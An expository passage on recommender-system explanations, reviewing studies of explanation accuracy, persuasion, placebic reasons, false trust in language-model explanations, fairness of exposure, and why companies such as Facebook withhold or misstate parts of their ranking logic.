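Most of these errors were underestimates. People who read personalised reasons gave the cameras 3.83 on average beforehand and 4.95 afterwards, so the explanations did not oversell the cameras. The reviews may account for part of the rise, since 326 of the 370 customer ratings for those cameras were good. In earlier work, Tintarev and Masthoff found that people considered overestimates less helpful than underestimates, especially for expensive products.

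The fourth experiment shows a weakness in the measure. The basic explanation, which said only whether a film was among the top 50 short films on a ratings site, had the smallest gap. But people who read it had no opinion in 28.9% of cases, and many others chose 4, the middle of the scale. A rating of 4 can move by at most three points, while a rating of 1 or 7 can move by six. An explanation that tells people almost nothing can look accurate, so a study should also report how many people declined to rate and the spread of the first ratings.

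### Changing a choice by selecting the remarks

Balog, Radlinski and Petrov (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of Explanation Bias*, studied choices instead of ratings. They asked 129 people which of 400 films they had seen and liked, and used three collaborative filtering methods to rank the unseen films for each person. Participants then repeatedly chose from sets of three films, one each from the top, middle and bottom thirds of their ranking.

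Beside each film, people saw four short remarks that crowd workers had taken from reviews, such as "suspenseful" or "predictable". Normally two were favourable and two unfavourable. In some trials, one of the three films had at least three favourable or at least three unfavourable remarks, while the other two films stayed balanced.

| Remarks shown | Chose best match | Chose middle | Chose worst match |
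|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 31% | 26% |
| Balanced for all three films | 40% | 28% | 32% |
| Mostly favourable for the worst match | 36% | 27% | 38% |
| Mostly unfavourable for the worst match | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| Mostly favourable for the best match | 49% | 25% | 26% |
| Mostly unfavourable for the best match | 37% | 34% | 29% |

The worst match became the most popular of the three films when shown with favourable remarks, and its share fell to 21% with unfavourable ones. The remarks all came from reviews, so selecting which ones to show was enough to change people's choices. Lists with thumbs-up and thumbs-down icons had more influence than the same remarks in sentences. The worst match's share ranged from 19% to 40% with lists and from 23% to 35% with sentences.

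The margins of error are 7 to 9 points, so the rise from 32% to 38% could be chance, but the difference between 21% and 38% is less likely to be. Nobody watched the films, so "worst match" means the film that the software expected the person to like least. Its predictions were probably rough, because even without remarks people chose the supposed best match less than half the time.

### Whether one explanation can serve every aim

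Balog and Radlinski (2020), in *Measuring Recommendation Explanation Quality*, tested whether readers notice when the seven aims of explanation conflict.

They collected descriptions of film tastes from 240 people. Crowd workers then recommended films to these people and wrote 7,340 explanations, each written for one of the seven aims, and other workers voted for the best ones. Finally, 107 of the original participants rated how well explanations written for them met each aim, on a scale from 1 to 4.

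Scores for persuasiveness, trust, satisfaction, effectiveness and efficiency rose and fell together, while transparency and scrutability were less closely tied to the others. Explanations did not always score best on the quality they were written to achieve. When people saw one film at a time, explanations meant to persuade scored 2.86 for persuasiveness, while those meant to help the reader decide well scored 3.27. With about 30 ratings per figure, that difference is not statistically significant. Explanations meant to win trust had the lowest trust score of all, 2.76.

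A synopsis from a search engine, the same for every reader, did about as well as the tailored explanations. It scored 3.12 for persuasiveness and 3.16 for effectiveness. It was significantly worse than the best explanations only on transparency, since a synopsis doesn't include the reason someone picked the film.

One text can therefore apparently serve five aims, but these scores record what people felt as they read. Balog and Radlinski measured effectiveness by asking people whether the explanation helped them determine how well they would like the film, and anyone who hadn't seen it could only guess. If a persuasive explanation also feels informative, its scores for persuasiveness and effectiveness will rise together whether or not the reader has learned anything. In the camera experiment, where people rated the item twice, those who felt best able to judge were the least accurate.

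### Reasons with nothing in them

Some explanations feel informative although they contain no information. The best-known evidence for the "because effect" comes from a psychology experiment by Langer and colleagues, in which a researcher asked people using a library photocopier to let her go first. When the favour was small, 60% agreed if she gave no reason, 94% if she said she was in a rush, and 93% if she gave the uninformative reason that she had to make copies.

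In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried the same idea on a mock diet app. They asked 30 people to plan meals for their "mother", who wanted to lose four to six kilos in three months. She disliked salad and wanted something else if it didn't affect the result too much. The app recommended a salad for lunch and offered two alternatives.

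Ten people saw no explanations, ten saw empty ones, such as "We need these details because they are necessary for the algorithm," and ten saw real ones. The real ones explained that the app calculated calories and nutrients from the mother's details, and showed how certain it was of its recommendation.

| Result, out of 10 people | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
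| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Agreed that they trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how the algorithm reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |

The groups are tiny, and if explanations made no difference, a gap of 0 against 4 would still occur about 9% of the time. Despite the equal numbers, people given real explanations also decided differently from those given empty ones. Five people with real explanations had information to weigh, and rejected the salad because the alternatives seemed nearly as good, even though the app was highly certain. Three people with empty explanations said they lacked the information to overrule the mother's taste.

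Other studies found that poor explanations can backfire. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* (2019), Nourani, Kabir and colleagues had people use image-classification software. Participants significantly underestimated its accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them. In a master's thesis, Papenmeier found that nonsensical explanations can reduce trust and that sensible ones did not lead people to trust a bad classifier.

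These results may not conflict with the diet study. Users can see when an explanation points to the wrong part of a picture, but "the algorithm calculated it" gives them nothing to disagree with. They can also see some of a classifier's mistakes immediately, whereas someone following a diet app may wait weeks to learn whether the advice was good.

### False trust in language models' explanations

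Language models can write a fluent argument for almost any answer, including a wrong one. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested how well people recognize when such an argument supports a wrong answer. They used hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry instead of recommendations, so they knew whether each answer was right.

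Participants were high school graduates who knew the subjects but could rarely solve the problems. Each judged eight answers from a language model, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgement. Each of the five groups of 25 people saw the answers in a different format.

False trust is the share of wrong answers among those that people accepted as right. With one-sided arguments, for example, people accepted 58% of the wrong answers and 74% of the right ones. There were as many wrong answers as right ones, so false trust was 58 / (58 + 74), or 43.9%.

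| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | False trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% |
| Argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% |
| The model's full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% |
| Summary of that reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided arguments and written reasoning persuade without informing, which their figures partly support. One-sided arguments led people to accept more wrong answers, but they increased acceptance of right answers by much more, and false trust was highest when people saw no explanation. Arguments for and against were the only explanations that clearly led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones than the answer alone did. But each group made only about 100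 judgements of wrong answers, so the gap between 58.0% and 46.9% could be due to chance.

After each problem, people also said whether the explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it had for 83% of the one-sided arguments, more than for any other format, although a different model had written those arguments after the AI had answered. The model's own written reasoning had the lowest share, at 56.5%.

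### When persuasion serves the user

Persuasion can sometimes help the person being persuaded. The mother in the diet study wanted to lose weight, and a good reason to eat the salad might have helped her do it. News services can make a similar case for steering readers to subjects they usually skip. *Explanations for Recommended Low-Interest News Articles Fail to Persuade Selective News Avoiders* cites a 2025 survey in which about 40% of people across 48 countries said they sometimes or often avoid the news, up from 29% in 2017. People who avoid the news are also less politically active.

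Two experiments, with 150 and 200 people in the United States, tested whether explanations could influence which news articles people chose. Participants chose between an article from their favourite news category and one from their least favourite. The less appealing article usually carried a line aimed at a common reason for avoiding news. One line said that the article focused on solutions, and another said that editors had checked its facts. A third read "This article is recommended by 82% of readers your age in your region."

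None of the lines significantly increased the share of people who chose the less appealing article, which was 22.3% overall in the first experiment and 28.8% in the second. The 82% line had the highest shares, 28.6% and 34.4%, but that could be chance. People found the lines easy to understand and fairly useful, but still mostly read what they already liked. The test was hard because it put favourite and least favourite topics side by side. About three-quarters of the participants read online news at least daily, so few of them avoided news altogether.

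People who said a line had caught their attention were far more likely to choose the article. Forstner and colleagues suggest that explanations may need to be more noticeable. But participants answered the question about attention after choosing, so those who had picked the article may have remembered its line better.

Whether such persuasion is manipulation depends partly on whose goal it serves. The mother had set her own goal, and an app that helps her reach it is doing what she asked. If the app recommended the salad because the supplier paid for the placement, the same sentence about calories would serve the supplier instead. The stated reason must also be true. The experiment assigned the lines to articles at random, so the 82% was not a fact about readers, and the 80% success rate in Herlocker's film study was also invented. This does little harm in a laboratory, but a news service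 that did it would be deceiving its readers.

Designers can test an explanation by asking whether they could tell the user what it is for. "We suggest the salad because you asked to lose weight, and it has 200 fewer calories than the pasta" states its purpose and is no less effective for it. A popularity figure would probably lose most of its effect if the app added, "We show you this number because people follow the crowd." The user should also be able to decline the recommendation and see the alternatives, as she could in the diet app.

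The two-rating measure needs an extra question in these cases. A dieter may enjoy the salad less than she expected and still be glad she ate it, so researchers should also ask her after the meal, and again some weeks later, whether the choice served her goal. They could ask news readers whether the article was worth their time. If an explanation raises clicks but makes people less likely to say yes to these questions, it has persuaded them against their own interests.

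### Giving reasons against an item

The results on exam problems suggest that an explanation should include reasons against an item as well as for it. A film service might write "You like slow thrillers, but this one is three hours long and many viewers disliked the ending." A user who hates long films can skip it, and one who doesn't mind the length can watch it with realistic expectations.

In a study of film choices by Balog and colleagues, showing two favourable and two unfavourable remarks for every film did not help people find the best match. They chose it 40% of the time, compared with 43% without remarks, and chose the worst match slightly more often. A fixed quota probably makes good and poor matches look equally mixed. Choices improved when the balance of remarks reflected how well each film matched, and half of the people chose the best film when the worst one had mostly unfavourable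 remarks. Designers should therefore base the number and weight of objections on the predicted match, and accept that some recommended items will look unattractive.

Showing the evidence behind a claim can also help. In the camera experiment, participants discounted a chart based on only six reviews and were suspicious of charts with no bad ratings. A shopper learns more from "Nine of the ten people who rated this liked it" than from "90% liked it", because she can see how few ratings the figure is based on.

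Eiband and colleagues recommend testing new explanations against empty ones as well as against none. If users trust a computed reason no more than "because the algorithm calculated it", the increase in trust may come simply from being given a reason. A service could run this test alongside the two ratings, including some items it expects the user to dislike. An explanation that helps people judge should lower their first ratings of those items.

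## Explaining recommendations and treating people fairly

An explanation can help the shopper who reads it even if the system serves other people badly. Some users get worse recommendations than others, often because the system has little data about them. Providers, the people and companies whose items are recommended, may get less attention than their items merit. They include sellers, musicians, news outlets and job seekers, and a job seeker who ranks low may never get an interview.

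### Exposure and interest

Exposure is the attention an item gets from its place in a ranking. People look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so researchers give each place a weight, usually 1/log2(rank + 1). The first place is worth 1, the second 0.63, the third 0.5 and the fourth 0.43. If two established brands hold the first two places in a list of four headphones and two newcomers hold the other two, the brands get 1.63 of the total weight of 2.56, or 64% of the exposure, and the newcomers get 36%. A shopping assistant that names only one product gives that product's seller all the exposure.

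Whether the 64–36 split is unfair depends on what shoppers want. If 70% of them would be interested in the brands' headphones and 40% in the newcomers', the brands have 1.75 times the interest and 1.75 times the exposure, which seems reasonable. If the figures are 56% and 54%, the brands still get 1.75 times the exposure, even though shoppers are only slightly more interested in their headphones.

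Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, give an example with six applicants for a software job. Employers' interest in the three men is 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, where 0.80 means that 80% of the employers who search would find the applicant relevant. For the three women it is 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. Sorting by interest puts every man above every woman. The men's average exposure is then 0.71 and the women's 0.39, which is 45% less, although average interest differs by only 0.03. (The paper says 30% less, apparently because it subtracts one average from the other.)

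Their software finds the most useful ranking that satisfies a chosen fairness rule. One rule gives both groups equal average exposure. In the job example, it lowers the ranking's usefulness to employers by only 0.4%, but the rule does not depend on employers' interest in the applicants. If their interest in the women were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, the rule would produce the same ranking, and about every second applicant would be unsuitable. Another rule avoids this problem by making exposure proportional to employers' average interest in each group.

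No fixed order of the six applicants gives the two groups exactly equal exposure. The software therefore assigns each applicant a probability of appearing in each position and uses these probabilities to draw a random order for each employer. An accurate explanation of why an applicant appears first would have to mention this random draw.

Exposure in proportion to interest can still be unfair if the estimate of interest is biased. Singh and Joachims note that the gap of 0.03 could come from 3% of employers being prejudiced against women. Software also has to infer interest, often from past clicks, and an item that few people have seen gets few clicks. *The Role of Relevance in Fair Ranking* (2023) describes several measures that divide exposure by inferred relevance or subtract one from the other, and all of them can mislead if the inferred relevance is biased.

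### Worse reasons for less active users

Explanations can be better for some users than for others. Fu, Xian and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness-Aware Explainable Recommendation over Knowledge Graphs*, examined this for explanations that consist of paths from a user to a product. Using purchase data from four Amazon categories, they classed the 5% of customers who bought the most in each category as active and the rest as inactive. They grouped customers by how much they bought because any shop can observe this, while data on gender, race or age are hard to obtain. They also note that poorer customers tend to buy less.

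They compared explanations by the pattern of each path, such as "you bought something, and the same brand makes this", ignoring the particular products. They measured diversity with Simpson's index, which ecologists use for species and which here gives the chance that two paths drawn at random from a user's set have different patterns. The chance is 0.2 for nine paths of one pattern and one of another, and 0.69 for ten paths split five, three and two among three patterns. Inactive users had less diverse paths.

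They also got worse recommendations from all three existing recommenders that Fu and colleagues tested, including the path-finding program of Xian and colleagues.

The remedy re-ranks the trained recommender's candidates without changing the recommender itself. Each candidate gets a fairness score, which is higher if its paths follow patterns that are rare in the user's history and if several patterns lead to it. The software then picks ten products per user to maximize the total of the original recommendation scores, under two constraints: the gaps between active and inactive users in recommendation quality and in fairness scores must both be smaller than they were with the original recommender. Finally, it orders each user's ten products by a mix of their recommendation and fairness scores.

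The table shows the results for the program of Xian and colleagues. The figures are NDCG, the measure of ranking quality, in percent.

| Category | Inactive users, before | Inactive users, after | Active users, before | Active users, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDs | 6.5 | 7.7 | 14.9 | 15.1 |
| Clothing | 2.8 | 3.1 | 4.2 | 3.3 |
| Beauty | 5.2 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| Phones | 4.9 | 5.3 | 7.6 | 7.8 |

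Recommendations for inactive users improved by 5% to 18%, although for CDs they were still half as good as those for active users. For clothing, the gap between the two groups nearly closed, but about three-quarters of that change came from worse recommendations for active users. Because only one customer in twenty is active, average quality still rose in every category.

The gap in fairness scores also narrowed, whatever weight the researchers gave to rare patterns and to variety. This doesn't show that inactive users got better explanations, because the researchers didn't ask them. Someone who has bought four things may have only one good reason to want a fifth, so a more varied set of paths could include weaker explanations. Diversity can't help a user who finds every path hard to follow. In Wang's news experiment, people with more AI competence gained the most from the same explanations.

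### Finding the features behind a gap

An explanation can also be about the unfairness itself and address the people who run the system. Ge, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Fairness in Recommendation*, looked for the product features that cause popular items to crowd out the rest. Their method, CEF, works as follows:

1. Build the Explicit Factor Model's two tables of interest and quality from customers' reviews, and train a neural recommender on them.
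2. Call the 20% of items with the most interactions popular and the other 80% long-tail. Count the places each group fills in users' top five, and compare the averages per item.
3. Take one feature and search for a small change to its values in both tables that makes the two averages more equal. The search minimises (gap in exposure)² + λ × (size of the change), where λ sets how much a large change counts against the result.
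4. Score the feature by how much the gap shrank, minus a penalty for the size of the change.
5. Repeat this for every feature and report the ones with the highest scores.

The penalty discourages large changes to the tables, which are likely to make the recommendations worse. To test the method, Ge and colleagues erased the highest-scoring features from both tables and ran the recommender again. They did the same with randomly chosen features.

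| Data | Long-tail share of places, nothing erased | 20 random features erased | CEF's top 20 erased | NDCG, random | NDCG, CEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 4.4% | 5.2% | 10.2% | 15.7 | 16.3 |
| Electronics | 5.2% | 5.3% | 10.3% | 15.3 | 14.1 |
| CDs and vinyl | 7.0% | 7.6% | 7.4% | 21.8 | 23.0 |

On Yelp, CEF's features did much better than random ones on both long-tail share and recommendation quality. On electronics, they roughly doubled the share of long-tail items but made the recommendations worse. On CDs, random features raised the long-tail share slightly more than CEF's did but reduced quality more. Even in the best results, exposure is far from equal, since long-tail items make up 80% of the catalogue but fill about 10% of the recommendation slots.

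The top features on Yelp were "meal", "cheese", "dish", "chicken" and "taste", which give the operator of a restaurant guide little to act on. A likelier cause of the unfairness is that the quality formula favours items that many people discuss. It gives an item zero for any feature its reviews don't mention, so a restaurant with thousands of reviews looks good on everything. Ge and colleagues say that erasing features narrows this difference in how items are represented. If the formula is the main cause, the operator should change it rather than remove individual features.

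The method also treats any departure from equal average exposure as unfair, even when users prefer the popular items. A later paper, *Counterfactual Explanation for Fairness in Recommendation* (2023), keeps the approach but looks for real-world attributes instead of words from reviews, seeking the smallest set that explains an exposure gap. *On Explaining Unfairness* (2024), an overview, also describes Dexer, which uses Shapley values to find the attributes that most affect a group's ranking.

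### What fairness to providers costs users

Giving some items more exposure means showing them to people who would otherwise have seen something else. *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations* (Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg, 2024) analyses when this hurts users. Suppose there are two films, and half the viewers have a 90% chance of liking A and a 10% chance of liking B, while the other half have the reverse. If everyone sees the film they are more likely to like, both films get equal exposure and no viewer is worse off. Now suppose all viewers have a 90% chance of liking A and a 10% chance of liking B. Showing B to 30% of them lowers the average chance of liking the film from 90% to 66%, and each additional viewer shown B lowers the average by the same amount.

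Fairness to providers and individual preference therefore conflict most where people's tastes are alike. Greenwood and colleagues proved a more general version of this result for two groups with opposite tastes, in which users lose least when the groups are of equal size. They then built a prototype that recommends new papers on arXiv, a site where researchers post scientific papers. On average, more than 47% of papers had less than a 0.0001% probability of reaching any user, even with as many users as papers. As the theory predicts, users with similar interests lost more from fairness to papers.

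Users the system knows little about could fare worst. In the theoretical worst case, a system that has to be fair to items gives these users the items that people in general like least, even if it also tries to protect whichever user is worst off. This is presumably because it has to show those items to someone and has no record of what these users dislike. In the prototype, users with little data did get poor recommendations, but fairness to papers didn't make those recommendations worse on average.

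### Telling users that fairness changed the list

When an operator adjusts a list of recommendations for fairness, "because you liked A" no longer fully explains the list. For *Fairness and Transparency in Recommendation*, Sonboli, Smith and colleagues (2021) interviewed 30 students at an American university about how they would want to be told about these adjustments. Half were studying computing or related subjects. The main example was Kiva, a platform where people lend small sums to borrowers who can't get ordinary credit. The researchers asked participants to imagine that Kiva had a recommender designed to be fair to borrowers.

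Very few participants had ever thought about fairness to providers. After a short discussion, many said it mattered to them, and most wanted the organisation to describe its fairness goals, either in a sentence or on a separate page. Several preferred one general explanation to a note on each item. Many wanted to know why lenders were neglecting borrowers in a particular region and what good a loan there could do.

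Some participants worried about manipulation. One called fairness-aware recommendation "manipulative in some sort of way" and wanted a short notice that the list had changed, one that didn't single out any items. Several participants wanted to choose between the fair list and the personalised one. Sonboli and colleagues recommend that an explanation define the fairness goal, give the motive for it and not push the user towards a decision.

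Letting users choose whether to see adjusted lists respects their preferences but limits what the adjustment can achieve. Suppose borrowers in a neglected region get 10% of the exposure in personalised lists and 30% in adjusted ones. If a quarter of lenders choose the adjusted list, the region gets 15%. An operator that wants the full 30% has to make the adjustment the default or compulsory, and should then tell users plainly what it has done.

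The students were interviewed about an imaginary system, so their answers don't show what they would do with a real one. Sonboli and colleagues warn that participants may have agreed with the interviewer out of politeness, and that people tend to answer approvingly about a charitable platform. People choosing a takeaway might care less about fairness. As with Blendle's readers, what people say they want may have little effect on what they do.

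### Why true reasons can hide an unfair pattern

An explanation can expose an obviously unfair reason for a recommendation, such as "we recommend this job because you are a man". But most unfair patterns don't appear in any single reason, so explanations may do less to make a system fair than many people hope.

Suppose a job site has 1,000 men and 1,000 women who are equally suited to a senior post. It shows the post to 300 of the men and 150 of the women, and tells each of them, "Your profile lists project management." This reason is true and passes the deletion test, because the post disappears if the user removes that skill. The 1,550 people who never saw the post get no explanation. The gap arises because the ranking favours people who logged in during the past week, which fewer of the women did. A woman who learned of the post elsewhere and asked why she hadn't been shown it might be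 told, truthfully, that she hadn't logged in recently. She still couldn't tell from this answer that the rule excludes more women than men.

The site can detect the pattern by comparing the rates, 30% for men and 15% for women, among people who are equally suited, which requires knowing users' gender and having a sound measure of suitability. Outsiders can audit the site by creating pairs of accounts that differ only in gender and comparing what each account sees. Such an audit detects direct use of gender but would miss the login rule unless the test accounts also log in as real men and women do. Singh and Joachims cite a study that examined image search results directly and found gender bias for a variety of occupations.

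Explanations become useful again once the count shows a gap. If the site computes a reason for each of the 2,000 people, including those who didn't see the post, and tallies the reasons by gender, "no recent login" will come up much more often for women. Ge and colleagues similarly search for the features behind a gap in exposure. Normally only the site's operator can do this, because it requires everyone's data.

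Explanations could make a system less fair. In the experiment by Balog and colleagues, favourable remarks drew viewers to films that suited them badly. A new seller with two reviews gives the software little to quote, so a shop that displays such remarks may add to the advantage of established sellers. Researchers seldom study fairness and explanations together. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (2026), a survey, reports that 15 earlier surveys typically covered only some of its main topics, which include fairness and its links with explainability.

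Group statistics can mislead because the result depends on how the auditor draws the groups. Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, measure inequality with the generalised entropy index, also used in economics. In one version, the auditor divides each provider's exposure by the average, squares the results, averages the squares, subtracts 1 and halves the answer. The index is zero if all providers get the same exposure, and it is exactly the sum of inequality between groups and inequality within them.

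For the four headphone sellers, the index is 0.059. When they are grouped as brands and newcomers, 63% of the inequality lies between the groups. If the sellers in first and fourth place were domestic and the other two foreign, only 12% would lie between those groups, so an auditor who checked only for bias against foreign sellers would find little wrong. Li and colleagues saw the same effect on Steam, a games platform. Most of the methods they tested showed much more inequality between groups of publishers when publishers were grouped by how often people played their games than by how many games they offered. They add that such a split describes the inequality but doesn't identify its cause.

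The index also has a setting that makes it more sensitive either to the least-shown providers or to the most-shown ones. Li and colleagues used beer reviews to compare four ways of re-ranking lists to make them fairer to breweries. With one of the two underlying recommenders, FairRec came out fairest when the index stressed the least-shown breweries, and PMMF when it stressed the most-shown. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) examines eight families of measures of fairness between individual items and lists five theoretical flaws, one of which is that a measure can give its fairest score whatever the system recommends. An operator that audits itself could therefore pick a measure that makes it look fair, so it should commit to its groups and its measure before it sees the results.

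## Why companies withhold parts of the logic, and what they show instead

In 2000, Herlocker, Konstan and Riedl imagined a video store that justifies its suggestions without revealing how it chose them, because it fears that competitors will copy its method. They also foresaw systems that claim to personalise recommendations while promoting the stock with the highest profit margin. Customers can't easily tell whether a store is protecting its method or hiding a profit motive, because in both cases it offers a film and a pleasant reason to rent it.

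Suppose Ana's film service sells films and ranks them by 0.9 × predicted interest + 0.1 × margin, with margins scored from 1 to 5.

| Film | Predicted interest | Margin | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4.43 | 1 | 3.99 + 0.10 = 4.09 |
| F | 4.20 | 5 | 3.78 + 0.50 = 4.28 |

The shop shows F. "Because you liked A" may truthfully explain why Ana's predicted interest in F is high, and it may even pass the deletion test, if F would disappear without her rating of A. But with equal margins the shop would have shown D, so it chose F over D because F has the higher margin. Margin needs a weight of only slightly more than about 5.4% to put F first.

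Ana gives up 0.23 of a star in predicted interest, too little to notice from one evening's film. The shop has to earn money, and few people object when a supermarket puts its profitable brands at eye level. But the label misleads Ana by giving her the impression that only her taste counted.

### The case for secrecy

The numbers in a formula like the shop's can be expensive to find, even if the finished formula looks trivial, because a company can only learn which settings work by trying them on customers. A competitor who reads the formula gets the result without paying for the failed attempts, and the company can't make it secret again. In *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media*, Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues criticize Facebook's explanations but accept that a platform may regard its "formula" for inferring users' interests as intellectual property.

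The risk of gaming is a stronger argument for secrecy, because it concerns users as well as the company. A high place in a ranking is worth money, so people who know the scoring rules will produce whatever scores well. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, publishes a long list of the signals it uses to rank posts from a user's friends, groups and followed pages. It gives less detail about the signals it uses to identify problematic posts, to guard against abuse. One signal on the list compares a website's popularity on Facebook with its popularity on the internet overall. A site that gets nearly all its visitors from Facebook could well be spam. If Meta published the exact ratio at which it starts to demote a site, a spammer could buy just enough outside traffic to stay below it.

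A full explanation can also expose other people, as when a customer can guess whose purchase led to a recommendation. Replacing names with a group doesn't always help. If a village has only three readers, "Readers in your village also bought this guide to divorce" makes the buyers easy to guess.

The last argument for withholding detail is that nobody would read a complete explanation. Meta's system considers thousands of signals for each post and has over 100 prediction models. The choice of ad depends on even more factors, including the bids of every competing advertiser and which users are online at the time, and Andreou and colleagues doubt that anyone could explain all this without overwhelming people. Haque, Islam and Mikalef (2025), in *To Explain Or Not To Explain*, interviewed 30 people who spend at least two hours a day on Facebook. The participants wanted short, non-technical reasons,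 mostly for content that seemed unfamiliar, and some control over how much they were told. Most had never seen such explanations and were describing what they imagined they would like.

### What each kind of disclosure gives away

These arguments apply to different things that a company could disclose. The table shows what Ana's shop might publish and who could use it.

| Disclosure | What the shop would publish | What a rival or seller could do with it |
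|---|---|---|
| Inputs | It uses customers' ratings and its own margins | Very little, since most shops have both |
| Main criteria | Predicted interest counts most, then margin | Sellers learn that a better margin helps |
| Weights | 0.9 and 0.1 | Sellers can work out the price of first place |
| Code | The whole program, including how it predicts interest | Rivals can copy the method, but not the ratings |
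| Goals | The ranking is meant to please customers and raise profit | Almost nothing |

Companies risk being copied mainly when they publish code, and less when they publish weights. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 suit one shop's customers and margins, so a rival could use them only as a first guess. Even the whole program would be of limited use without the ratings it runs on. Large companies also publish methods voluntarily. Netflix has described the transformer that builds its homepage, and Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook improves its ranking of short videos. Each day, Facebook asks viewers in a randomly chosen share of sessions to rate from 1 to 5 how well the video they just saw matches their interests, then trains a small additional model on the answers. A competitor could copy this idea quickly, but would need answers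 from its own viewers.

Some companies publish descriptions of their ranking methods, which suggests they don't think every such description gives competitors an advantage. This doesn't prove that publication is harmless, because companies choose what to publish and may withhold their most valuable methods.

How much gaming a disclosure invites depends on how easily sellers can fake the signal it reveals. If the seller of D knew the shop's weights and F's score, it could offer the shop a better price, raise D's margin score from 1 to 3 and beat F by 4.29 to 4.28. The shop would earn more on D and Ana would get the film she is likelier to enjoy, so only the seller of F would lose. If the formula counted reviews instead, the seller could buy fake ones, and everybody else would lose. Secrecy doesn't entirely prevent gaming, because a large seller can try out hundreds of product descriptions,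 see which ones rise, and learn much of what publication would have revealed to small sellers too.

Personal data can leak through explanations that refer to other people, or through published records and models trained on those records. The weights 0.9 and 0.1 reveal nothing about any customer. To avoid overloading customers, a company can keep the text beside an item short and still put the details on a separate page for journalists, researchers and the occasional curious customer. The Facebook users in the study by Haque and colleagues asked for something like this when they said they wanted to control the amount of information.

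None of the four arguments justifies hiding goals. Competitors already know that shops aim to make a profit, and a sentence such as "we also take our profit into account" identifies no customer and takes two seconds to read. The sentence could make customers trust the shop less, which is probably the real deterrent. In Ana's case, lower trust would be better calibrated, because she has reason to look at the second film on the list too.

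### What Facebook told people about its ads

Facebook's "Why am I seeing this?" button for ads gave researchers an unusually good chance to check a platform's explanations, because anyone who buys an ad knows whom they asked Facebook to show it to. People outside a company don't know why it recommended a particular post.

For their 2018 paper, Andreou and colleagues persuaded 35 co-workers and relatives to install a browser extension that recorded the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations for them, 26,173 ads in all. The researchers then ran 135 ad campaigns targeting attributes that Facebook had assigned to these volunteers. Of these, 96 reached at least one volunteer, so the researchers could compare the targeting they had chosen with the reason Facebook gave.

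| What the advertiser chose | What Facebook told the user |
|---|---|
| Two or three attributes, all required | Only one of them |
| Two attributes of the same type | The more common one, in all 52 explanations collected |
| A demographic attribute and a type of behaviour | The demographic one |
| People who do not have a certain attribute | Nothing about the exclusion |
| An attribute bought from a data broker | The broker's name, but not the attribute |
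| No location | The user's current location, as a possible further reason |

The clearest error concerns location. Andreou and colleagues set no location in 65 campaigns, yet every explanation said the advertiser might want to reach people living in or near the user's location. They suspect that the software filled in the user's location whenever the advertiser left it blank, and they don't believe Facebook intended to mislead anyone.

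The one attribute that Facebook named was true of the user. It would also pass the deletion test, since the advertiser required all the attributes and a user without that one would not have been eligible. But it was the least informative one. When a campaign combined video games, an interest Facebook ascribed to 915 million people, with photography, ascribed to 659 million, the explanation mentioned only video games. A dishonest advertiser could hide a sensitive attribute by adding a very common one. For example, if an advertiser targeted millennials with a particular financial behaviour, the explanation would probably name only their generation.

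Facebook replied that it aims to catch malicious advertisers in the review that every ad must pass before it appears, according to Quartz's *Why am I seeing this ad explanations on Facebook are incomplete*. This review may stop some of them, but it doesn't help users who want to know which of their traits an honest advertiser used.

The volunteers were not typical Facebook users, but one wrong explanation is enough to show that explanations can be wrong. The rules in the table for choosing which attribute to show are less certain. For example, the rule about demographics and behaviour is based on three campaigns that used exactly that pair, though campaigns that added a customer list gave the same result.

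None of the ten kinds of explanation in the data included a price. To make sure the volunteers saw the ads, the researchers bid €25 per thousand views, when Facebook was suggesting €7 to €8. The high bid must have been a large part of the reason a volunteer in Saarbrücken saw an ad for a holiday in Saarbrücken, but Facebook explained the advertiser's choice of audience and left out its own auction. Ana's shop similarly explains her taste and leaves out its margin.

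A second page listed the attributes Facebook had inferred about each user, with reasons. Of 9,929 reasons, 97% were too vague to act on, such as that the user had liked some page related to the topic, without naming the page. The researchers also found 205 attributes that advertisers had evidently used to reach 24 of the volunteers but that never appeared on those volunteers' lists.

Facebook has since added more settings, including a "See less" option for ad topics. In a randomized study, choosing it for ads about weight control or parenting did not significantly reduce the number of such ads, and people could not learn from the accompanying explanations why the ads kept coming.

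### Labels on posts and videos

Reasons for ordinary posts are harder to check. Since late 2022, TikTok has let users open a panel called "Why this video", which gives reasons such as the user having liked or commented on similar videos, following the account, or living in a country where the video is popular. YouTube has placed a line under some videos from unfamiliar channels to tell the user that viewers of another channel also watch this one.

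Such labels identify an input but not its weight. "Popular in your country" is also true of thousands of videos that TikTok did not show the same user, so popularity alone can't explain why it chose this one. An outsider can catch some false labels by creating an account that never comments and checking whether TikTok ever cites its comments. Testing whether popularity affected the choice would require running the ranking again without it, which only TikTok can do.

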